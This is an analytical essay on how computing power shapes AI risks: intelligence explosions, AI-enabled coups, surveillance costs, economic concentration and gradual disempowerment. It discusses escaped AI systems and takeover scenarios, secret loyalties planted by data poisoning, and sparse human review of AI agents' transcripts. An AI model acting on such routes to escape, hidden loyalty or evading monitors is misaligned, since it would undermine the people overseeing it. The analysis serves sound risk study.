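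An escaped system seems unlikely to close a gap this large by stealing computing power, buying it or waiting, unless powerful people help it. A takeover is therefore less likely to come from an escaped system than from one working inside a major developer, at least while the developers hold most of the best models and chips. An escaped system could still do enormous harm. It would need only a few chips to give advice on making a biological weapon, and a system that could credibly threaten to use such a weapon would not need to outnumber anyone.

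## Could AI research speed itself up without more computing power?

The companies with the most chips already use AI to write code and run experiments. If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, they might discover better methods for building AI, and the improved systems would then discover still better methods. Researchers call the extreme case, in which progress keeps getting faster without any more chips, a software intelligence explosion.

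Several other scenarios become much more dangerous if this can happen. Defenders now have some months to repair their software before attackers get equally good models, but those months would help little if the best models improved tenfold in that time. A company six months ahead of its rivals might gain enough power to overrule a government, and a misaligned system could become unmanageable between two safety reviews. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that an AI-driven surge in technology would be enough to cause most of the challenges the paper discusses. If an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is impossible, AI can improve only about as fast as the chip supply and human researchers allow, which gives everyone else more warning.

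### When does progress feed on itself?

A more efficient method lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. If efficiency doubles, so do the number of copies and the research effort. Progress accelerates if this doubled effort produces more than one further doubling of efficiency. If it produces less than one, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the number of copies keeps growing.

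Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate of improvement as:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × R^λ

Here A is the quality of the methods, R is research effort and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement gets harder to find as methods get better. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. In the long run, each doubling of research effort produces λ ÷ (1 − φ) doublings of efficiency, so this ratio has to be above 1 for AI research to keep speeding itself up.

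Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If the ratio is 2, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within three and a half years. If the ratio is 0.5, the next three take 24, 48 and 96 months. Software cannot improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also includes the distance to its limits, along with the size of the initial speed-up and the diminishing returns to parallel work.

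The evidence on this ratio is mixed. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues that found it could be above 1, although the results varied by area. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

### The compute objection

Research effort depends on chips as well as the number of researchers, because an idea for a better training method is worth little until somebody uses chips to test it. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand people used before might spend most of their time waiting for results.

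Economists describe this kind of problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. With K for experimental compute and L for research labour, human or AI, it is:

R = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is positive, enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If ρ is negative, it cannot. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, the labour term disappears, and research effort approaches a ceiling:

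R → (αK^ρ)^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) × K

With α = 0.5 and K = 1, the ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1 and 32 when ρ is −0.2. The table shows how research effort grows as labour increases while the stock of chips stays fixed. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so the table includes it too.

| ρ | σ | 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
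|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 320 | 315,000 | No ceiling |

Any negative ρ rules out the runaway version of the scenario, unless φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. But even with a negative ρ, the limit on research speed could be high. If research went 32 times as fast, ten years of progress at today's rate would take less than four months. It would actually take longer because ideas would get harder to find, but progress could still be fast enough to cause most of the dangers people worry about.

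People can be a bottleneck, just as chips can. If AI did nine tenths of a research project instantly and humans had to do the remaining tenth at their usual pace, the project would go only ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two benefits of better AI: it does more research per chip, and it can take over tasks that only people could do before. The paper leaves out experimental and training compute and covers only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour.

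### Why the crucial number is hard to measure

Doubling the labour raises research effort by 33 per cent when ρ is −1 and by 47 per cent when it is 0.6. The increase is 40 per cent when ρ is −0.2 and 41 per cent when it is 0, a difference too small to detect in real data from an AI company. But a million times the labour multiplies research effort by 24 when ρ is −0.2 and by 1,000 when it is 0. No laboratory has run on a fixed stock of chips with even a thousand times its usual workforce, so any estimate of the effect is an extrapolation from much smaller changes.

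Some modellers assume that ρ is 0, which makes research effort equal to labour raised to one exponent multiplied by compute raised to another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an exponent of 0.7 for labour, because wages make up about 70 per cent of American spending on research and development. Ryan Greenblatt has used 0.55 for AI research. With a thousand times the labour and the same compute, research effort would rise about 126-fold if the exponent is 0.7 and 45-fold if it is 0.55.

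Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by buying far more computing per researcher, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. They estimated σ at 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, which would allow an explosion if returns to research are high enough.

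Another version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. These have become more expensive, because frontier models have grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The same data therefore support either side of the argument, depending on how large an experiment researchers are assumed to need.

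The data are also very limited, with only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply that experiments took more compute than the final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the years, both results could be wrong, especially the second, because the assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources.

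### Can better methods make experiments cheaper?

Eth and Davidson accept that experiments take a lot of computing power and that training a model from scratch takes months, but they think an explosion could happen anyway. They note in their summary of the paper that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for both in the past, so experiments and training runs could get faster as the methods improve. In the formula, K would effectively grow with the same number of chips, and the ceiling would rise with it.

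AI research could speed itself up without more computing power if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. If a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the compute for an experiment to a tenth, the same chips can run ten times as many. But developers usually spend such gains on a better model. If experiments have to be scaled up to match the new model, the developer can run no more of them than before. Whitfill and Wu assume that experiments must scale this way in the second version of their analysis.

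Much therefore depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. If a test that uses a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-scale one, a developer can run a thousand tests for the same compute. AI systems that were better than human researchers at drawing conclusions from small tests could learn more with the same chips. But the advantage of Transformers over older designs seems to grow with scale, so small tests can miss some of the most valuable discoveries or make them look minor.

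### How well models choose experiments

A researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI models on this skill with eight AI research problems that they wrote and have kept private. The model being tested could propose experiments and interpret the results, but a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

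Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts from organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt was the baseline. If the expert took 40 hours of chip time and a model reaches the same final score in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent range from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

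Better judgement about which experiments to run can speed up research even when limited computing power means that additional labour cannot. If a laboratory chooses experiments 2.3 times as well, its chips do the work of 2.3 times as many, and the ceiling rises in the same proportion. With ρ at −1, it would rise from 2 to 4.6.

The models also got somewhat better results by thinking for longer between experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Claude Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning while it waited for results, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38 per cent, at 53 per cent greater cost. This is a small direct test of whether thought can replace experiments, but the uncertainty range runs from a 14 per cent loss to a 118 per cent gain, so the extra reasoning may have had no effect.

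There are good reasons to doubt that a frontier laboratory would see the same improvement. The models now match the experts' results much sooner, but they are pulling ahead of those results far more slowly. Their final scores, regardless of how soon they reached them, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The problems are also small, and scoring a solution is quick and reliable. When the researchers hid the scoring method in a variant with four problems, the multipliers of two models fell to 49 and 40 per cent of their previous values, although with so few problems the drops were not statistically significant.

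The models rarely checked whether an improvement was luck. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment. The models also didn't invent anything fundamentally new in the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified. The human experts didn't either, so solving the problems may not have required it.

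TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to solve, whereas a laboratory has to choose which problems to use its chips on. Models seem to be much better at running a research project than at choosing one. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers agreed with each other about 77 per cent of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers published the following year. The proposals matched the broad directions of the real work but fell far short on concrete approaches.

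### Has AI already sped up AI research?

METR examined Anthropic's progress with unusual access to internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

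Anthropic was also buying a lot more computing power. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, and that METR's estimate leaves this out. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of research requires about 3.5 times as much labour if the stock of chips is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 per cent to less than half once the extra compute is included.

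AI assistance may not be the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. The likely cause then was large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up in three of four capability measures at about the time reasoning models appeared, which fits this explanation of OpenAI's jump. If Anthropic's jump was also a one-off, it is weak evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating.

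Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen before, shows another sign of acceleration. OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, using text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that the ratio could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one draws the trend lines.

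The seven-fold figure is so large partly because OpenAI had previously made little progress in reducing loss. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear.

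Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a jump matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest that this is because models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens.

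None of these measurements shows what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years before the loss began to fall quickly. Bigger training runs, better human ideas and help from AI all lower the loss, and the curve does not separate their effects.

### What the forecasts depend on

Economists and forecasters have combined these estimates into models of the whole process, with very different results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers possible shortages of human labour, data, and compute for experiments, training and running models. According to Jaffe and Sherburn's summary, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index must raise research effort by about 17 per cent for progress to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at only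 about 9 per cent, but they leave out improvements in the choice of experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn added these, assuming that their results carry over to frontier research. Progress in a laboratory run entirely by AI would then sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. If a third of the research budget still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments also took more than about 30 per cent of the budget. Automating most of the work may therefore not be enough to make progress self-sustaining.

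They also put their numbers into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool from the AI Futures Project. With the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, chose in August 2026, better research judgement alone causes runaway progress in 51 per cent of simulations. With the TasteVal trend, this rises to 88 per cent. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans, moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance that it arrives before 2030 rises from 46 to 69 per cent. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The extrapolations assume that a trend that began only in December 2025 will continue for years.

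Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation from METR's work on Anthropic would put full self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates may be wrong or that progress may hit a bottleneck.

### Who could have an explosion on fixed hardware?

AI research that speeds up without more computing power may still use a lot of it. AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips. If a developer has a tenth of a rival's chips but uses the same methods and divides its chips in the same way, it has about a tenth of both K and L. The formula then gives it about a tenth of the research effort, whatever the value of ρ. People who disagree about the compute objection should therefore still agree that the largest developers have a big advantage.

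The time this advantage saves depends on λ. The smaller developer takes ten times as long to make the same progress if λ is 1, but only about three times as long if large research efforts are wasteful enough that λ is 0.5. The escaped AI population that could rent 8,300 chips would have about 1/200 of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Progress that took OpenAI six months would take that population about a century if λ is 1, or seven years if λ is 0.5.

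These times apply only if each group has to make its own discoveries. A better training method may take only a few pages to describe, and a rival that steals it gets the benefit without repeating the experiments. To stay far ahead, a leading group would have to keep its methods secret as well as its models, probably while thousands of its own staff and AI agents were using them.

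## Does seizing or keeping political power with AI depend on controlling computing power?

The leaders of a company that kept its best AI methods to itself might use them to take over a state, or to help a president do so. A government could use fairly ordinary models to watch its whole population, and a few firms could legally come to dominate an economy. These scenarios need very different amounts of computing power, and a lead over everyone else matters in only some of them.

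### Seizing a state

People who stage a coup need soldiers to obey them, or at least stay in their barracks, and officials to keep working afterwards, and any of these people can refuse. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel recalls the East German border guards who would not shoot their fellow citizens on the night the Berlin Wall fell. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle: AI workers who obey a single leader, hidden loyalties built into models, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. They are considering AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, which is far beyond anything available when they wrote.

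A leader who wants obedient AI workers needs authority more than computing power. In one of Forethought's examples, a president tells every department to use AI systems that prioritize the president's instructions and make only minimal legal checks. In another, an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone settling which takes priority. A coup would not require automating the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

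Running such a workforce takes a lot of computing power. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, against about 1,800 for an American employee, so roughly 400,000 copies could cover the hours of a civil service of two million people. The example model from earlier would need 20,000 H100s for this at its maximum theoretical speed, or about 280,000 Blackwell chips at the much slower speed for agents with very long inputs. That many Blackwell chips would fill one of the world's biggest data centres. A rich government could rent or commandeer them, and it would make no difference if other people had more chips.

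Staying in power might take far more computing power. Forethought warns that strikes and civil disobedience could stop working once AI can replace the strikers. The American workforce is about 160 million people, and covering their hours would take about 32 million copies of an AI. At best, those copies would need 1.6 million H100s, close to all the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. In practice, they would need perhaps 22 million Blackwell chips, over six times as many as Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Much of the work would also need robots. A general strike should therefore remain a serious threat to a new dictator for longer than a mutiny in the civil service.

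Secret loyalties depend much less on controlling computing power. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one where someone has deliberately made a model advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this. The plotter needs a way to influence the model's training, but this takes very little computing power compared with the training itself. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of all tested sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. They list company insiders and foreign states among the likely attackers.

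A trigger of that kind is much cruder than a model that schemes for years on somebody's behalf, and Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not capable of such scheming. *Secretly Loyal AIs* argues that a plotter would have gained nothing from making Claude Opus 4 secretly loyal, and would wait for a model that could carry out a coup, persuade people with superhuman skill or pass its loyalty on to later models. Only a developer with a great many chips can be the first to build such a model, but the plotter only has to work for that developer.

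Fewer people are now in a position to notice an executive tampering with a model. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that around 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August. The company's monitoring programs flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. People still set the overall direction and decide what to release, although the share of research work that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Pistillo and colleagues are mainly worried about misaligned agents, but an executive who wanted to tamper with a model would benefit from the same lack of scrutiny. The executive may soon be able to instruct AI agents to do the work instead of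 having to persuade or deceive a team of engineers.

Exclusive access is the mechanism that depends most on a lead in computing power. People with equally good AI advisers and hackers can hold each other in check. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink because frontier models keep getting more expensive, AI research may start to speed itself up, and governments may merge the existing projects. It cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. The leaders are now a few months ahead of open-weight models, and at that rate of progress the same lead would be enormous.

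Forethought also gives reasons to expect more developers, though it finds them weaker. A database of the most expensive models lists entries from four groups before 2020 and from more than twenty since. Companies can also catch up cheaply or steal a rival's work. Events so far have favoured the view that there will be more developers. For example, Moonshot AI caught up with Mythos 5 at hacking within months.

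One person inside a leading AI company could use its lead without buying any chips. A chief executive could demand a version of the newest model without safeguards and assign it more computing power than anyone else gets. The extra computing power can make a large difference, as when OpenAI's o1 went from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent on a mathematics competition by using more of it to answer the questions.

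Forethought's proposed safeguards target insiders. Developers would tell outsiders who is using their AI, for what purpose, and with how much computing power. Large internal projects would need approval from more people than small ones. Auditors and several branches of government would have the same access to the strongest systems as the company's executives. Limiting the size of data centres would do little to stop a president from ordering loyal AI from a willing supplier.

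### Watching a whole population

Governments already collect more data than their staff can read. Dwarkesh Patel points out that American law gives people little protection for records they share with a bank, phone company or email provider, and agencies can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology says profiling millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical" but is now trivial.

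The calculation supports Bader. Suppose that each of 330 million people produces 20,000 tokens of speech and text a day, or around 15,000 words, and that a model with 10 billion active parameters reads all of it:

330 million people × 20,000 tokens × 2 × (10^10 parameters) ≈ 1.3×10^23 FLOP a day

1.3×10^23 FLOP ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ (4×10^14 FLOP/s per chip) ≈ 3,800 chips

Renting about 4,000 chips costs about $70 million to $210 million a year, or 20 to 60 cents for each person watched. A country of 10 million people would need about 120 chips. Turning the speech into text would add only about 1 per cent, based on Puri's estimate for a call centre. Real systems should also come closer to this chip estimate than they do to the ceilings for AI workers, because reading uses chips more efficiently than writing.

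Processing video takes much more computing power than processing speech and text. Dwarkesh Patel assumes 100 million cameras in the United States, one frame from each every ten seconds, and 1,000 tokens per frame. That is 8.6×10^14 tokens a day, about 130 times as many. At ten cents per million tokens, he estimates the cost at about $30 billion a year. The table uses the same model and rental prices as the text calculation, except where noted.

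| What the model processes | H100s needed | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|
| All speech and text | 3,800 | $67 million to $200 million |
| All speech and text, with 100 billion active parameters | 38,000 | $670 million to $2 billion |
| 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds | 500,000 | $9 billion to $26 billion |
| 100 million cameras, one frame a second | 5 million | $90 billion to $260 billion |

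A rich state could manage everything in the table except the last row, which would take about a quarter of the world's AI chips as of the end of 2025. A sensible agency would use less computing power anyway, with simple software to discard frames in which nothing moves and small specialised programs to read number plates and match faces. Costs are also falling. Dwarkesh Patel expects a tenfold drop each year, which would bring his $30 billion figure down to $300 million in two years. A fivefold drop each year would bring it down to $1.2 billion.

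For most governments, the main obstacles to mass surveillance are therefore getting the data and having enough people to act on the results, rather than chips. Most private cameras and conversations are not connected to any government system. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, American police would receive 330,000 false alarms a day. Using a model ten times as large to recheck everything from those people would add only 1 per cent to the computing, but someone would still have to question or arrest whoever remained on the list.

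Several governments have begun to use language models for this kind of work. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian research institute ASPI, describes how the Chinese authorities use language models and other AI to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent in advance. Drawing on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, it also describes how they have encouraged private firms to compete to supply the tools. The OECD's *China's AI-Driven Censorship and Surveillance Target Human Rights* (2025) records the use of language models to monitor communication in minority languages.

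Epstein (2026), who works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, a campaign group, says in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* that US federal agencies use Palantir and Babel Street to combine personal data, including precise locations, into huge databases. Faiza Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon could use the commercial language models it has bought against Americans. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret. None of these accounts describes a system that reads everything a population says, but they suggest that the obstacles to one are now mostly legal and political.

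AI could also do work that used to require informers. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines the FBI running hundreds of invented online personalities that spend months earning the trust of protest groups. Under the ceiling used earlier, 500 such agents could run on 25 H100s.

AI companies can refuse to take part. In early 2026 Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and lost its contract. OpenAI made a deal instead. An OpenAI staff member writes in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that both sides explicitly understand that the models will not be used for domestic mass surveillance, including by analysing data that anyone can buy. Such limits may not last long. Dwarkesh Patel argues that a government that is refused could wait a year or so and run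 an open-weight model, which does not have to be the best in the world to take notes on a camera feed.

### Control of an economy by a few firms

People who call AI concentrated may mean different things. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* distinguishes between who develops the leading models, who runs them as a service, and who decides what they do. A handful of firms could develop all the best models while hundreds of others host them and millions of customers choose the tasks. The essay finds that development and the supply of services are both becoming concentrated, but that control is still widely spread.

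One commenter objected that control depends on the other two, because whoever owns the hardware and the models can cut everyone else off, and probably would once AI became powerful enough. The author replied that Amazon has the final say over its servers but lets customers run what they like on them, because it earns its money from those customers. Contracts and law could protect AI customers as they protect people with bank accounts. This reply is convincing as long as renting out AI is the best use of it. A company that could earn more, or gain more power, by keeping its AI workers for itself would have much less reason to care about losing customers. The author also concedes that a government could nationalise the industry, which would mean that the government had real control all along.

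*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes much further, claiming that the computing needed for frontier models has already created an oligopoly of five companies, that more users bring more data and therefore better models, and that the resulting concentration of power will be nearly impossible to reverse. In this account, the firms with the most chips have the best models, everyone else comes to depend on those models, and the firms use that dependence to gain political power.

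The weakest point in this scenario for now is customers' dependence on one AI supplier, because a customer whose supplier raises prices or imposes conditions can switch to a rival, or to an open-weight model a few months behind. Forethought notes that the world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labour, and firms whose AI replaced much of it could in principle collect a large part of that sum. But if several firms sell similar AI, competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running it. Most of the profit could then go to whoever owns the scarce chips, electricity and sites for data centres. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a company or country with a temporary lead might make it permanent by buying up semiconductor materials and the best places to generate power before others saw their value. Owning hardware may therefore matter more in the long run than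 owning the best model, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a rare test of the last step, in which a company turns others' dependence on it into political power. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, which could bar military contractors from using its models in their work for the Pentagon. A guest on WBUR (2026) said the government meant to "basically try to end you as a company". Dwarkesh Patel mentions other means of pressure the government has, such as permits for the power stations that data centres need, competition law, and federal contracts with the firms that supply Anthropic's chips and funding.

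Although Anthropic was using more than a million H100-equivalents at the time, it could not make the government accept its conditions. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld another version by two votes to one. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

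The case counts against the idea that companies with a lot of computing power can dictate to a state. It is less reassuring about the concentration of power itself, because the government kept the power. Competition prevented Anthropic from forcing its terms on the Pentagon, but it also made Anthropic's refusal to help with surveillance much less effective, since the Pentagon could go to a rival.

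The balance could change if AI becomes harder to do without. Dwarkesh Patel suggests that large technology companies would drop a Pentagon contract worth a small fraction of their revenue if forced to choose between it and their AI supplier. That would give the supplier political power. How long that power lasted would depend on whether rivals could catch up. Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect that an early advantage in using AI to build AI will grow into a lasting one.

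### A single national project

Some people want to settle the contest between companies and the state by merging the leading developers into one government-controlled project. In 2024, an American congressional commission called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence.

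A project that merged the five leading American AI developers would have an unusually large share of the world's AI compute. Together, the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, 3.6 times as much as OpenAI had. The merged project would also no longer need to run the same experiments in five places.

Davidson and Hadshar weigh the arguments for such a project. American companies would no longer race each other and neglect safety to stay ahead. Thieves would have fewer security systems to attack, and the government could defend the project with its best people. By pooling chips, the United States might build a long enough lead over China to slow down when the technology became most dangerous.

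But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, so the lead might not grow. A single project would also have no competitors able to examine its work and expose wrongdoing, and less reason to sell its best systems. This increases the danger of a coup, because secret loyalties would be hardest to detect if no outsider had comparable AI to look for them. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though they stress their uncertainty.

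Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion by rejecting the comparison with nuclear weapons. He argues that AI is more like industrialisation because it changes every part of the economy. Free societies, he says, dealt with the weapons that industry made possible by restricting those weapons, not by putting the state in charge of every factory. He also fears that governments would abuse even much milder forms of regulation.

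The disagreement depends partly on which catastrophe seems more likely. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who thought the chance was much higher, and that one project would be more careful than five, might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship. The single project's founders could try to reduce that risk by letting many companies sell access to its models and by giving courts and legislators power over it. But competing firms have to offer access to survive, while a project with no rivals could withdraw it whenever its leaders chose.

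## Do a gradual loss of human influence and war between states depend on computing power?

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing it in a coup. Firms, governments and audiences might each find that AI serves them better than people do, and keep choosing it until human wishes have very little influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named this scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* and described how it could happen.

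### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because economies, states and cultures cannot work without people. Shops stock what people want because people have wages to spend. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given many of them a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even destructive ideologies are limited, because they tend to disappear with the communities they ruin.

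These pressures weaken if AI does the work. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers find fewer skilled people and have more reason to use AI. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content. Each change also makes the others harder to resist, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money to influence politicians and public opinion.

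In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

Thousands of firms with equal shares of the world's compute could bring about gradual disempowerment, even if no AI system sought power, and competition between the firms would probably speed it up. Breaking up the largest AI companies might make a coup less likely, but it would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment.

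### How many workers could the world's chips replace?

The economy as a whole would still need enough inference compute to do the work. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, compared the number of tokens that OpenAI's models process each day with the number a person processes when reading, thinking and writing. They estimated 7 million digital workers in Epoch AI's text of the article, though its summary gives "tens of millions". Both figures cover only tasks that AI could already do.

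The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimated that half an hour on an H100 does as much as an hour of expert human labour, again only on tasks that models can already do. The world has about a billion knowledge workers. If each works 1,800 of the 8,760 hours in a year, replacing them all would take:

1 billion × 1,800 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 205 million people at work at any moment

205 million × 0.5 ≈ 103 million H100-equivalents

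That is about five times as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that pace, it would reach this size by the middle of 2027.

The estimate could easily be too low. Chips generate tokens much more slowly for agents with very long inputs. At that rate, 205 million copies writing 100 tokens a second would need about 140 million Blackwell chips, more than 40 times as many as Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. An agent might not have to write that fast to replace a person, so 140 million is probably closer to an upper limit.

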